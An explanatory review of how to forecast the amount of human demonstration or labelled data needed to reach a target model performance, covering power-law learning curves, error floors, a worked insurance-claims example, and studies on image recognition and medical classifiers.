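# Predicting how much human demonstration data a target performance level requires

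## The prediction problem: from a pilot dataset to a data requirement

Many machine learning systems learn a task by imitating recordings of people doing it. Developers train a model on the recordings, then test how often it handles new cases correctly. More recordings usually help, but each one takes somebody's time, so a team that has collected a few wants to know how many it will need to reach its target performance. Researchers have asked versions of this question about medical diagnosis, machine translation, image recognition and robotics.

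A *demonstration* is a recording of what someone saw and did at each step of a task. *Behaviour cloning* trains a model to output the action the demonstrator took in the same situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats it as ordinary supervised learning, which involves collecting demonstrations, choosing a type of model and a loss function (a number that grows as the model's action departs from the demonstrator's), and adjusting the model until the loss is small. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to write down what makes an action good, because demonstrations capture things that are hard to specify. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

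Suppose the clerks at an insurance office record themselves entering 200 claims. A model trained to copy 100 of the recordings enters 60% of new claims correctly, and one trained on all 200 enters 70% correctly. The office wants 95%. Its 200 recordings are the *pilot dataset*, and the smallest dataset with which the same training method would reach 95% is the *data requirement*. This situation is common. *OS-Marathon* (2026), a set of test tasks for software agents, notes that each insurer has its own claim portal and forms, and that adapting a general agent to such a workflow typically means collecting data and training further, which few small teams can afford. Some existing collections of office recordings are also about this size. *Work2Skill* (2026) includes 350 curated demonstrations of people using ordinary software, although its method turns them into written guidance for agents instead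 of training a model to copy them.

### The learning curve and the power law

A *learning curve* plots a model's performance against the number of training examples. Many people also use the term for a plot of performance against training time, which Viering and Loog call a training curve (*The Shape of Learning Curves*, 2021). The difference matters here because training longer on the same 200 claims does not show how another 200 would affect performance.

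It is easiest to plot error, the share of cases the model gets wrong, so that 95% accuracy becomes 5% error. Most learning curves drop quickly and then flatten, and the usual formula for that shape is the *power law*:

error = a·n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of examples and a sets the overall height of the curve. The *error floor*, c, is the error that remains however much data of the same kind the team adds. This error may remain because some claims lack the information needed to enter them properly, because the model is too small, or because the demonstrators disagree with one another, as medical experts often do.

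The *exponent*, b, determines how much more data it takes to reduce the error. Halving the error above the floor takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is four times as much if b is 0.5, about ten times if b is 0.3, and 1,024 times if b is 0.1. Viering and Loog cite one large study of translation, language, image and speech models with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error above the floor takes about seven times as much data at the upper end of that range and about 20,000 times as much at the lower end.

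When a learning curve follows such a formula over a wide range of dataset sizes, researchers call it a *data scaling law*. The evidence for the power law is decent but not conclusive. Viering and Loog found that it often fits well once it includes a floor, but they consider it only a good candidate for deep networks because few studies seriously tested it against other formulas. They also collected cases in which more data made a model worse.

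### Two forecasts from one curve

A fitted curve can be used to predict either the performance at a given dataset size or the dataset size needed for a given performance, and the two forecasts are easy to confuse. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) lists them as separate questions, under the names "maximization" and "minimization".

*Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) reports an early successful performance forecast. The researchers had 60,000 images of handwritten digits and a new network that would take three weeks to train on all of them. They trained it on sets of up to 12,000 images, fitted power laws to its errors, and predicted that with all 60,000 it would make less than half as many errors as an older network. When they ran the full training, the measured error was close to the prediction. However, they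 already had all 60,000 images, while the insurance office has to decide how many demonstrations to collect.

The program in *Seer* (Kadie, 1995) ran a learning algorithm on samples of the available cases, fitted a curve to the results, and used the curve to calculate how many examples a chosen accuracy would need. In the thesis's opening example, the target was 78.8% accuracy and the program predicted that 218 examples would be needed. Training on 218 examples gave very nearly 78.8%. The same curve put the best accuracy attainable with unlimited examples at 86.2%, so it predicted that no number of examples would reach 95%.

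Solving the power law for n, with E as the target error, gives

n = (a/(E−c))^(1/b)

This formula magnifies errors in the curve because it divides by E−c, the gap between the target and the floor, which may be tiny. It then raises the result to the power 1/b, which is two or more for a typical exponent. For small errors, the percentage error in n is roughly the error in the curve's height divided by the product of b and the gap. With an exponent of 0.415 and a floor of zero, a curve that is one percentage point too high or too low near a target of 5% makes the estimated data requirement wrong by about half. Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, found this problem with image recognition models, which led them to compare several formulas and collect data in repeated rounds.

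### The insurance office's forecast

The office has measured 40% error with 100 examples and 30% with 200, and its target is 5%. Two measurements aren't enough to determine the formula's three unknowns, so the office has to make an assumption. The natural choice is to assume a value for the error floor.

With a floor of 0, each doubling of the data cuts the error by a quarter. That gives b = 0.415 and a = 2.70, and the requirement is about 15,000 examples.

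With a floor of 4%, the pilot errors are 36 and 26 points above the floor, so b = 0.469, a slightly faster decline than before. But the target is only one point above the floor, and reducing the gap from 26 points to one takes about 206,000 examples.

With a floor of 6% the curve never gets down to 5%, and no number of examples will do.

All three curves pass exactly through both pilot points:

| Assumed floor | Exponent | Error at 50 | Error at 100 | Error at 200 | Error at 400 | Error at 15,000 | Examples for 5% error |
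|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.415 | 53.3% | 40% | 30% | 22.5% | 5.0% | about 15,000 |
| 4% | 0.469 | 53.8% | 40% | 30% | 22.8% | 7.4% | about 206,000 |
| 6% | 0.503 | 54.2% | 40% | 30% | 22.9% | 8.7% | never |

If each recording takes five minutes, 15,000 of them would take one clerk about eight months of full-time work, and 206,000 would take nearly ten years. Yet the three curves give similar performance forecasts, differing by less than four points even at 15,000 examples, 75 times the size of the pilot.

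Collecting more pilot data would be a slow way to find out which curve is right. The office could train on 50 of its existing recordings at no extra cost, but the curves differ by less than a point at that size. If it doubled the pilot to 400, the curves with floors of 0 and 4% would still be only 0.3 points apart. To tell them apart with reasonable confidence, it would have to test the model on roughly 90,000 claims, even ignoring the variation between training runs.

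Ordinary measurement noise would also distort the forecast, even if the office knew its error floor was zero. A test on 500 claims measures a 30% error rate with a standard error of about two points. If the second pilot result had been 29%, the forecast would be about 8,800 examples, compared with about 28,600 if it had been 31%.

The choice of target matters a great deal. If the office settled for 90% accuracy, the three error floors would give estimates of about 2,800, 4,500 and 7,100 examples, a wide range but one a manager could plan around. The estimates spread further apart as the target error rate approaches the floor, and the target in Kadie's successful forecast was more than seven points below the estimated accuracy ceiling.

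Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, found a similar pattern with a method that doesn't use a pilot curve. They took 32 labelled examples, measured how closely the changes each would make to the model's weights agreed in direction, and predicted the data requirement from that. Following the predictions meant labelling an average of 219 examples too many for a target of 70% of human-level performance, and 1,115 too many for a target of 95%.

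The office probably could not look up a similar task's requirement instead and have much confidence in it. Je and Raffel trained one language model on 30 text tasks, with between 50 and 5,000 examples of each. The model reached human level on some tasks after a few dozen examples but needed thousands on others, and its accuracy before any training on a task was a poor predictor of how many it would need. On some tasks performance barely moved at first and then jumped, so a small pilot would have suggested that more data would not help. On two large sets of exam questions, one of them medical, the model was still below about three quarters of human level after 10,000 examples.

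### How well a pilot pins down the floor

The office's predicament can arise even with more than two measurements. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (Hoiem, Gupta et al., 2020) fitted the power law with a floor to an image classifier's errors at four training sizes, 50, 100, 200 and 400, and repeated the fit 100 times with freshly drawn measurement noise. The fitted curves extrapolated well to a size of 1,600, but the estimated floor varied widely between fits. Changes in height, exponent and floor can offset each other, leaving the curve almost unchanged near the data. This is harmless when forecasting performance a few doublings away, but it can make an estimated data requirement useless when the target is close to the floor.

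Improving the fitting software does not remove the ambiguity. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) studied the same family of curves for large training runs, with computing power on the horizontal axis. On artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit implied computing needs that differed by a factor of 74.6 for the same result. On four published sets of real training runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure found implied needs that differed by factors of 14 to 146, though part of that spread arose because the standard procedure had stopped short of the best fit.

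The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an error in estimating the floor also distorts the exponent, and recommends fitting on small runs and checking the prediction against a larger one. This advice is sound but of limited use to the office, which can fit on 100 recordings and check at 200. The decision concerns 15,000 or more, and a check at that size would require the recordings the office is trying to budget for.

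### What every forecast takes for granted

All of this supposes that the future dataset extends the pilot's curve. Anyone who extrapolates a learning curve makes four assumptions:

- the training recipe stays the same;
- the new data is of the same kind as the old;
- the test conditions do not change;
- the score measures what the team actually wants.

The *training recipe* is everything held fixed while the data grows: the model, its starting weights, the training length and the settings. Starting weights often come from *pretraining* on a large general dataset, and further training on the target task is called *fine-tuning*. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) used simulated demonstrations to fine-tune a pretrained robot model to move a chess king between named squares. With 10,000 demonstrations, the model succeeded in 29% of attempts shortly before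 the end of training. It finished at 60% when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) fell to zero over the last tenth of the run, and at 49% without that change. Training length mattered at least as much. After 9,000 updates, 1,000 demonstrations gave 10% success and 10,000 gave 11%, so a team measuring its learning curve at that point would have concluded that data had stopped helping. After 165,000 updates, the same two datasets gave 32% and 60%.

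The best settings change with the size of the dataset, so the team has to choose them with equal care at each size rather than keep every setting fixed. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of increasing size and saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size. They needed 256 to get an accurate one.

The assumption about data fails if, for example, the office finishes its pilot with two experienced clerks and then has temporary staff make the remaining thousands of recordings. Kadie recounts an experiment by Gaines with a program that learned rules for fitting contact lenses. The program needed 18 cases if they were hand-picked critical ones, 90 if they were representative and correct, and 326 if a quarter of them contained errors. With 10% errors and one irrelevant piece of information added to each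 case, it needed 1,970.

The amount of demonstration data a robot needs can depend on how long it has to complete the task. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings by experienced and inexperienced robot operators on a simulated task, placing a nut on a rod. With 25 seconds per attempt, a robot trained only on inexperienced operators' recordings needed 1.55 times as many recordings to reach the same success rate as one trained on experienced operators' recordings. With 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11, because most of the difference came from robots that had learned to do the task slowly. On a second task, moving a can between bins, the longer limit reduced the ratio only from 1.88 to 1.61.

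The remaining question is how to score the model. *Open-loop* testing compares single predicted actions with the demonstrator's, while *closed-loop* testing lets the model act and continue from the results of its own actions. The closed-loop result is usually a *success rate*, the share of complete attempts that succeed. Open-loop scores are easy to obtain but can mislead badly because, as *Physical AI* points out, each action changes the situation the model faces next, and the demonstrations may not cover that new situation. In Kripner and Straka's chess task, the open-loop error after about 79,000 updates was between 22 and 24 millimetres for every dataset from 100 to 10,000 demonstrations. Success rates for the same datasets ranged from 8% to 48%. A learning curve based on the open-loop error would have been almost flat, so it could not have given a meaningful data requirement.

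## Image recognition: fitting a curve and solving it for the dataset size

Researchers in image recognition can check forecasts of dataset size because they have large collections of labelled pictures. They can forecast from a small part of a collection, then use the rest to see how many pictures the target actually required. Accurate forecasts matter to anyone who pays for labels, because labelling is slow. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) estimates that outlining the objects in 100,000 street scenes takes between 170 and 460 days.

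*How Much More Data Do I Need?*, an earlier study by Mahmood and colleagues at NVIDIA, is the standard statement of the fit-and-solve method. They tested several formulas on seven image datasets, and their main finding was that a formula can predict accuracy well and still give a poor estimate of how much data is needed.

### The procedure

The team starts with a pilot dataset, a target accuracy and a limit on how many times it can go out and collect more. It then works through these steps:

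1. Cut the pilot into nested subsets, each containing all of the smaller ones. If the pilot is 10% of a collection, the subsets might hold 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10%.
2. Train the model separately on each subset and measure its accuracy on the same test images every time.
3. Fit a formula to the measurements by least squares, which means choosing the constants that make the sum of the squared gaps between curve and measurements as small as possible.
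4. Solve the formula for the dataset size at which it reaches the target, and collect the difference.
5. Retrain on everything and measure again. If the model is still short of the target, add the new measurement to the old ones, refit and go back to step 4.

The first three steps take computing time but need no new labels. They cover only a narrow range of dataset sizes. In the example, the largest subset is five times the size of the smallest, but the team may want a prediction for a dataset ten times larger than the pilot.

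### Four formulas

Mahmood and colleagues compared the power law with three other curves that rise quickly and then flatten. In the table, n is the number of images, each formula gives accuracy in percent, and θ1, θ2 and θ3 are fitted constants.

| Name | Formula | Behaviour with very large datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | θ1·n^θ2 + θ3 | levels off at θ3 if θ2 is negative, otherwise keeps rising |
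| Arctan | (200/π)·arctan(θ1·(π/2)·n + θ2) + θ3 | levels off; the gap to the ceiling halves with each doubling of the data |
| Logarithmic | θ1·log(n + θ2) + θ3 | never levels off; each doubling adds about the same number of points |
| Algebraic root | 100n / (1 + \|θ1·n\|^θ2)^(1/θ2) + θ3 | levels off at a speed that θ2 sets |

The last column explains most of the differences between the estimates below. The office measured 60% accuracy with 100 recordings and 70% with 200. A logarithmic curve through these points gains ten points per doubling, so it reaches 95% at about 1,130 recordings. It also reaches 100% at 1,600 and keeps rising, which is impossible. A curve whose gap to the ceiling halves with each doubling, as arctan's eventually does, has to level off at 80% to pass through the same two points, so it never reaches 95%. The power law with no error floor gave 15,000 recordings. The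 two measurements don't favour any of these answers over the others.

### What happened on ImageNet

ImageNet contains about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In the experiment by Mahmood and colleagues, a model needed 900,000 of them to reach 67% accuracy.

When fitted to the first 600,000 images, the four formulas predicted accuracy at larger dataset sizes to within 1 to 6 percentage points, but their estimates of the data requirement were off by 120,000 to 310,000 images. With 600,000 images already in hand, the team would have had 300,000 left to buy, so the largest error was about the size of the remaining purchase.

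When fitted to a pilot of 125,000 images, all four curves diverged from the true one. A team choosing its formula by error in predicted accuracy would have picked arctan, which had the lowest. But the arctan curve reached the target at about 4.5 million images, five times the true figure and more than three times the size of ImageNet. A curve that flattens slightly too early can predict accuracy closely over a wide range of dataset sizes and still reach the target at a far larger size than the true curve does.

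### Collecting in rounds

A team can limit the effect of a bad forecast by collecting data in several rounds and refitting the curve after each. To test this without thousands of training runs, Mahmood and colleagues measured accuracy at a series of dataset sizes, joined the measurements with straight lines and treated the result as the true learning curve. They started each simulation with 10% of a dataset (20% for one dataset), allowed one, three or five rounds, and divided the final amount of data by the smallest amount that would have reached the target. A ratio of 1 is ideal, a lower ratio means the team missed its target, and a higher one means it collected data it did not need.

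Mahmood and colleagues report on their project page that, with one, three and five rounds, arctan's ratios were consistently above 1, while those of the power law, the logarithm and the algebraic root were consistently below 1.

If an estimate is too low, the team can collect that much data, measure performance closer to the target, and refit the curve. If an estimate is too high, the team has already collected the extra data, so further rounds do not help the arctan formula, which tends to estimate high. The poster for the study (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends planning about five rounds with a formula that tends to estimate low.

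Even then the total tends to fall a little short, because a formula that underestimates the data needed in the first round usually does so in the last round too. To correct for this, the researchers add a number of points, called the *correction factor*, to the target before solving. If the target is 67% and the factor is 2, they solve for 69%. They found the factor by running the simulation on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten categories for which they already had all the data, and then used it for the other datasets. With the correction, using the three formulas that had estimated low mostly led to collecting somewhat more than the minimum but less than twice as much. With the correction and five rounds, the worst case reported on the poster was 1.5 times the minimum.

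With only one round, the correction can go badly wrong. On a task from the nuScenes driving dataset, in which the model draws a map of the road from above using a car's camera images, one corrected round led to an estimate of over 20 times the data required. This is probably because the correction is a fixed number of points, while the data needed to gain a point varies widely. On the office's zero-floor curve, raising the target from 90% to 91% adds 29% to the data requirement, and raising it from 95% to 96% adds 71%. A margin learned on CIFAR-10 has no particular meaning on a task with a different score and a flatter curve. With five smaller rounds, the team would see the mistake before collecting all the excess data.

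### How often the method misses

*Optimizing Data Collection*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reports failure rates for this method. They fitted the power law, solved it for the dataset size, and counted how often the model was still below its target after the last round of data collection. For each dataset, they tried many targets, from one point above the pilot's accuracy up to the accuracy with the full dataset. The table compares these failure rates with those of their alternative, Learn-Optimize-Collect (LOC).

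| Dataset and task | Power law, 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | LOC, 1 round | LOC, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, naming the object | 99% | 75% | 56% | 37% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, naming the object | 100% | 95% | 86% | 60% | 29% |
| CIFAR-100, naming the object | 56% | 48% | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| BDD100K, labelling each pixel of a street scene | 77% | 31% | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| nuScenes, mapping the road from above | 95% | 71% | 62% | 52% | 0% |
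| PASCAL VOC, drawing boxes around objects | 36% | 8% | 6% | 25% | 0% |

Many of these failures may be small. Where the power law did succeed on ImageNet, it had collected at most about 1% more new data than necessary, which suggests that its estimates were approaching the required amount from below. But a model that has to pass a fixed threshold before release still fails if it misses by a tenth of a point.

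LOC estimates a distribution of possible data requirements instead of a single best value. It resamples the measured points at random many times and fits a curve to each resample. It then weighs the price of each image against a penalty for missing the target. In the follow-up's example, a start-up pays about $1 per image and would lose $1,000,000 in profit if its car-mounted detector isn't good enough in five years. With one round left, the best policy is to keep buying images until the probability that the next one brings the model up to the target, multiplied by the penalty, drops below the price of an image.

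LOC fails less often because it buys more images. Mahmood and colleagues found that when LOC succeeded with a single round of collection, it had collected 49% more new images than necessary on ImageNet and three times the necessary number on BDD100K. With five rounds, the excess fell to 10% and 35%. These results also depend on very large penalties for missing the target, between one million and 100 million times the price of an image. A team facing a smaller penalty would rationally buy fewer images and miss the target more often.

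### Using the formulas as limits

Arctan tends to overestimate the requirement and the other three formulas tend to underestimate it, so Mahmood and colleagues suggested in the original study solving all four and treating the lowest and highest answers as approximate limits. The true requirement lies between them as long as at least one formula overestimates it and at least one underestimates it.

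The one-round column of the table gives an idea of how dependable the lower limit is, because a team with one round misses its target exactly when the estimate is too low. The power law's estimate was a valid lower limit for all the CIFAR-10 targets, 99% of the ImageNet targets and 95% of the nuScenes targets, but only 56% of the CIFAR-100 targets and 36% of the PASCAL VOC targets. For the remaining targets, the interval would have had a valid lower limit only if the estimate from the logarithm or the algebraic root was too low.

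The intervals can also be too wide. With the 125,000-image pilot on ImageNet, the upper limit was five times the true requirement. A team could use an interval that wide to judge whether its project is conceivable, but it would be little help in setting a budget.

### Very small pilots

A 10% pilot of ImageNet is 125,000 images, far more than most teams have. In *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023), Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues at Amazon used pilots of about five images per category. They took models pretrained on general photographs and fine-tuned them on 16 classification and 10 object-detection datasets.

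A power law without a floor is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Jain and colleagues found that the measured curves bend at first, with error falling slowly while there are only a few images per category, and straighten out later. A power law fitted to the slow part therefore tends to predict that progress will stay slow. It overestimated the data requirement on 11 of the 16 classification datasets, whereas Mahmood and colleagues, using much larger pilots, had found that it underestimated the requirement. So whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the size of the pilot, and adding a correction factor to an estimate from a very small pilot would often make it worse.

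Their *piecewise power law* has a curved part and a straight part:

log(error) = θ1 + θ2·log(n) + θ3·(log n)², for n up to a switching point N

log(error) = θ4 + θ5·log(n), for larger n

The two parts must meet at N with the same height and slope, which fixes θ4 and θ5 and leaves four unknowns. Five measurements from a tiny pilot barely constrain N, because many values fit them well. So the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict N using the learning curves of other datasets. They always excluded the dataset they were testing from the training data.

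The piecewise version cut the average error in predicted accuracy from the power law's 9.2 points to 5.8 (37%) across the 16 classification datasets, and from 3.6 to 2.4 (33%) across the detection datasets. Choosing N with hindsight would have reduced the classification error to 3.8, so the guess at N accounts for about 2 points of the remaining error. The plain power law was better on four of the classification datasets and one of the detection datasets.

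The gains in data requirements are less straightforward. For each dataset, the researchers set the target at the accuracy reached with 90% of the full data, then compared the amount of data collected with the amount needed. The table converts some of their results into ratios, where 1 is again perfect.

| Dataset | Power law, one round | Piecewise, one round | Piecewise, up to five capped rounds |
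|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | over 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 9.4 | 16.5 | 1.2 |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 39.8 | 70.6 | 2.0 |
| iCassava (plant diseases) | 2.7 | 90.3 | 1.5 |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In a single round, the better formula gave worse estimates on three of these five datasets. Most of the improvement came from capping how much data was collected in each round. After each fit, Jain and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in predicted accuracy at each dataset size, and collected data only up to the size where the margin (three standard deviations) exceeded five points. Then they retrained and refitted. On average this took between one and five rounds, depending on the dataset. Their headline reductions in over-estimation, 76% for classification and 91% for detection, leave out the datasets where the power law's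 estimate was more than ten times too high.

Jain and colleagues ran a side experiment that bears on how much to trust comparisons between formulas. They repeated Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with the same subset percentages but their own training runs and fits. The published errors were 39.0 points for the power law and 8.0 for arctan. In the repeat, they were 0.9 and 2.9, which reversed the ranking. The ranking also reversed on CIFAR-100. Jain and colleagues caution that the subsets and training recipes differed. Still, a 39-point error on a smooth curve looks more like a failed fit than a wrong formula, and a team that tries the method should at least plot its fitted curve before solving it for the dataset size.

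The power law's average error rose from 9.2 points to 13.8 when the researchers used one learning rate for every subset instead of choosing the best of three for each.

### What the simulations leave out

All of these simulations are kinder than a real project in at least three ways.

Every additional image is a random draw from the same fixed collection, and the model stays the same. A company that photographs more streets over several years will probably meet neither condition.

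The researchers set every target at or below the accuracy that the full dataset gives, so all the targets are achievable. The experiments therefore don't test whether the method can detect an impossible target, such as the office's target would be if the floor were 6%.

The extrapolations are also modest. From a 10% pilot, the furthest target is ten times the pilot's size, while the office's lowest estimate required a 75-fold extrapolation. Jain and colleagues extrapolated further on CIFAR-10, from 250 images to 45,000, and the power law's estimate was over 1,000 times too high.

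### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have mostly applied the method to medical images, where labels come from doctors and are expensive. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, fitted power laws to chest X-ray classifiers for 21 findings. They used between 5 and 50 positive cases of each finding, added five normal X-rays for every positive one, and repeated each training run ten times. They trained only a final layer on top of frozen pretrained image models. The target was an AUC of 0.90, meaning the model gives an X-ray with the finding a higher score than a normal one 90% of the time.

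The estimates ran from 8 cases to over a million, mostly because of differences between the pretrained models. For a mass in a lobe of the lung, the estimate was 53 cases with a model called XraySigLIP, 7,605 with XrayCLIP, 156,000 with Rad-DINO, and over a million with an older network pretrained on everyday photographs. The first three were all pretrained on about a million medical images, so knowing that a model was pretrained on the right kind of image is not enough to predict how many cases it will need.

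Nechaev and colleagues conclude that 50 to 100 positive cases are often enough to predict final performance, and the error of their accuracy forecasts did fall quickly up to about that number. That error measures how well they predicted performance, but some of their estimates of the data required look wrong. For collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), the fit for XraySigLIP implied that 67 cases would give an AUC of 0.90, but the same model trained on all the available cases reached only 0.81. Atelectasis is one of the most common findings on chest X-rays, so the full set almost certainly had more than 67 cases. For a dilated oesophagus, the estimate was 161 cases and the AUC on all the data was 0.82. The largest estimates can't be checked because the experiments stopped at 1,000 positive cases.

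A second medical test involves *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses which images the doctors should label next. Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, compared nine ways of choosing on four sets of scans and photographs. For each method, they fitted a four-constant curve to the first 10 to 30% of the labels and solved it for the number of labels needed to reach a target accuracy. They recommended the method that needed the fewest labels, favoring the steadier one in a near tie. On ultrasound images of fetuses and photographs of skin lesions, the recommendation from a 20% pilot matched the one from the complete curve. On the other two sets, the recommendation settled once the pilot reached 25 to 30% of the labels.

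This is decent evidence that a pilot can rank methods, but weaker evidence that it can predict the number of labels needed, because the pilots often had more labels than the estimated requirement. On the fetal images, the 30% pilot had about 2,100 labels, and eight of the nine methods were estimated to need fewer than 1,500 to reach the 85% target. On the brain scans, the pilot had 1,500 labels and the recommended method was estimated to need 895. In those cases the team would have passed the target during the pilot, so solving the curve is closer to interpolation than to forecasting.

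The fitted ceilings were poor where the curves were still rising. On the skin photographs, six of the methods had a fitted ceiling of 100%, although none of them got past 75.6% with all 4,953 labels. Another method had a fitted ceiling of 54.7%, so the procedure ruled it out as unable to reach the target, but the method later reached 68.7%. This is the most worrying error for a manager, since it would lead them to cancel a project for the wrong reason.

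Machnio and colleagues also calculated how much the estimate changes with the target. For brain scans chosen at random, the estimate for 95% accuracy was 1,800 labels. Moving the target from 90% to 99.5% changed the estimate by 7,107 labels, more than the 5,000 scans in the training set. Clinical thresholds often change after experts or regulators review the first results, so a team may want to solve its curve for a few nearby targets before choosing one.

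Outside medicine, some teams have used the method to plan datasets so large that they could not check the prediction. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on nested sets of 5,000 to 100,000 satellite images, fitted a power law to the results, and solved it for the dataset size needed to reach a given loss. The fit used only three dataset sizes, and a curve with three unknowns can usually pass exactly through three points, so the fit could look good even if the formula were wrong. The team also chose its learning rate on the smallest set and kept it for the others, which may have changed the curve's shape.

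*Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar* (2025) is more open about the uncertainty. It estimated how much radar data a model could use before more stopped helping. The researchers trained a small model directly on the test data to estimate the lowest possible loss, then extended their measured trend in loss until it reached that level. This gave 100 times their existing dataset of about a million samples. A second estimate, based on when similar image models stop improving, gave a range of 10 to 1,000 times. Their best guess was 100 million samples.

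## Medical classifiers and a database of learning curves: how uncertain a forecast is

Medical pilot studies often have only a few hundred images because clinicians have to label them, and a team applying for money to collect more has to say how many it needs. The team could take the lowest and highest answers from several formulas as an interval, but it wouldn't know the probability that the interval contains the true number. Some medical researchers have tried to estimate that probability.

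### An early method for clinical text

Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting sample size required for classification performance*, fitted the power law with an error floor to the performance of clinical text classifiers. Reviewers had labelled thousands of sentences from hospital discharge summaries by whether the patient was a current smoker, a past smoker or a non-smoker. The researchers trained a classifier on 16 sentences, then 32, then 48 and so on, and fitted the curve to the first part of the results. They gave more weight to results from larger training sets, because those better predict performance at still larger sizes.

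They made 568 fits to 12 learning curves, eight from text and four from a set of waveforms. Depending on the curve, between 80 and 560 labelled examples were enough to predict accuracy at larger sample sizes to within about one percentage point. Weighting reduced the average error on 11 of the curves and made no difference on the other. Single fits could still be badly wrong, and the worst one for telling smokers from non-smokers, with sentences drawn at random, was off by 11 points. In *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding*, Chang, Rashid and colleagues (2023) later found that weighting also helped on film reviews, cutting the power law's average error from 0.78 points to 0.44.

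Figueroa and colleagues also calculated a confidence interval from how much the three constants could vary while the curve still fit the pilot data. The interval narrowed as labels were added, and the widest intervals tended to accompany the largest forecast errors. But the calculation assumes the formula is correct, and they warned that their intervals may be optimistic.

Their tests were also easier than a real pilot. Each point on a curve averaged 100 repeats drawn from a pool of thousands of labelled sentences, and the 1,000-sentence test set was larger than any of the pilots.

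*Machine Learning for Diagnosis of Hematologic Diseases in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* fitted the same formula to a classifier of lower-spine scans and estimated that 85% accuracy would take more than 553 training samples.

### A range instead of a single curve

In *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets*, Harvey, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a *Gaussian process* to get a range that allows for the formula being somewhat wrong. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. Its mean curve is the best guess at the overall shape, and it includes a rule for how far the true curve may stray from that guess.

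Their preferred mean is the power law, written for a score instead of an error:

score = (1 − ε) − a·n^(−b)

Here ε is the error floor, so 1 − ε is the ceiling. The rule for straying is a covariance, which describes how similar the deviations from the mean are at two dataset sizes, n and n′:

covariance = σ²·exp(−(log n − log n′)² / (2λ²))

The constant σ sets how large the deviations can be, and λ sets how quickly their correlation falls as the dataset sizes move apart. If λ is 1, the deviations have a correlation of 0.79 when one dataset is twice as large as the other, and 0.07 when it is ten times as large. Another constant, τ, accounts for the noise in each measurement.

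A pilot gives about five measurements, which is too few to determine all these constants. Harvey and colleagues therefore put a *prior* on four of them, meaning a distribution of plausible values chosen before looking at the results:

- Measurement noise, τ, should rarely move a score by more than 3 points.
- Deviations should be strongly similar only between sizes within a factor of about 1.5 of each other.
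- The spread of the forecast should take up much of the gap between the pilot's best score and a perfect one, but not all of it.
- The floor, ε, can lie anywhere between the lowest value that experts consider possible and the error of the pilot's best model. If that model scored 70% and the experts think 95% is the most anyone could achieve, every floor between 5% and 30% is equally plausible.

The program finds the constants that best balance fit to the pilot data against agreement with the priors. For any larger dataset, it adjusts the mean curve for the pilot's deviations from it and gives a bell-shaped distribution of scores, cut off at 0 and 100%. The middle 95% of that distribution is the forecast range.

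Far from the pilot, the adjustment shrinks to zero and the range becomes a band of constant width around the mean curve. The program also uses single best values for the floor and the exponent, so the band leaves out most of the uncertainty about them. This is a serious omission when estimating a data requirement. In the insurance office's case, uncertainty about the floor alone moved the estimate from 15,000 examples to 206,000.

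### How often the truth fell inside

Harvey and colleagues tested the method on 15 yes-or-no tasks from six datasets: two of chest X-rays, two of head CT scans, one of breast ultrasound and one of heart ultrasound. They trained only a final layer on top of an image model pretrained on everyday photographs. Each pilot had 360 images, from which they took subsets of 60, 94, 147, 230 and all 360. The score was again the AUC, and the errors below are in points on a 100-point scale.

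At sizes up to twice the pilot, the power-law version had a median error of 0.9 points across the 15 tasks, and the largest error was 2.2 points. Only nine tasks had enough images for a longer test, which covered sizes from 804 to 20,000 images, or 56 times the pilot. The two pneumonia tasks stopped at about 4,000 because there were no more children's X-rays. The median error over these sizes was 1.7 points.

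| Task | Error up to 2 times the pilot | Error beyond 2 times | Scores beyond 2 times that fell inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue | 0.33 | 1.72 | 100% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.86 | 3.51 | 60% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.43 | 2.08 | 100% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 0.23 | 1.09 | 100% |
| Viral pneumonia | 1.05 | 3.54 | 33% |
| Heart ultrasound, long-axis view | 0.13 | 0.40 | 100% |
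| Heart ultrasound, short-axis view | 0.45 | 0.45 | 100% |
| Heart ultrasound, four-chamber view | 0.41 | 0.62 | 100% |
| Heart ultrasound, two-chamber view | 2.17 | 1.97 | 60% |

About 85% of the scores in the last column fell inside ranges that should have held 95% of them. Most of the misses were in three tasks, so the ranges were too narrow for some tasks and probably too wide for others.

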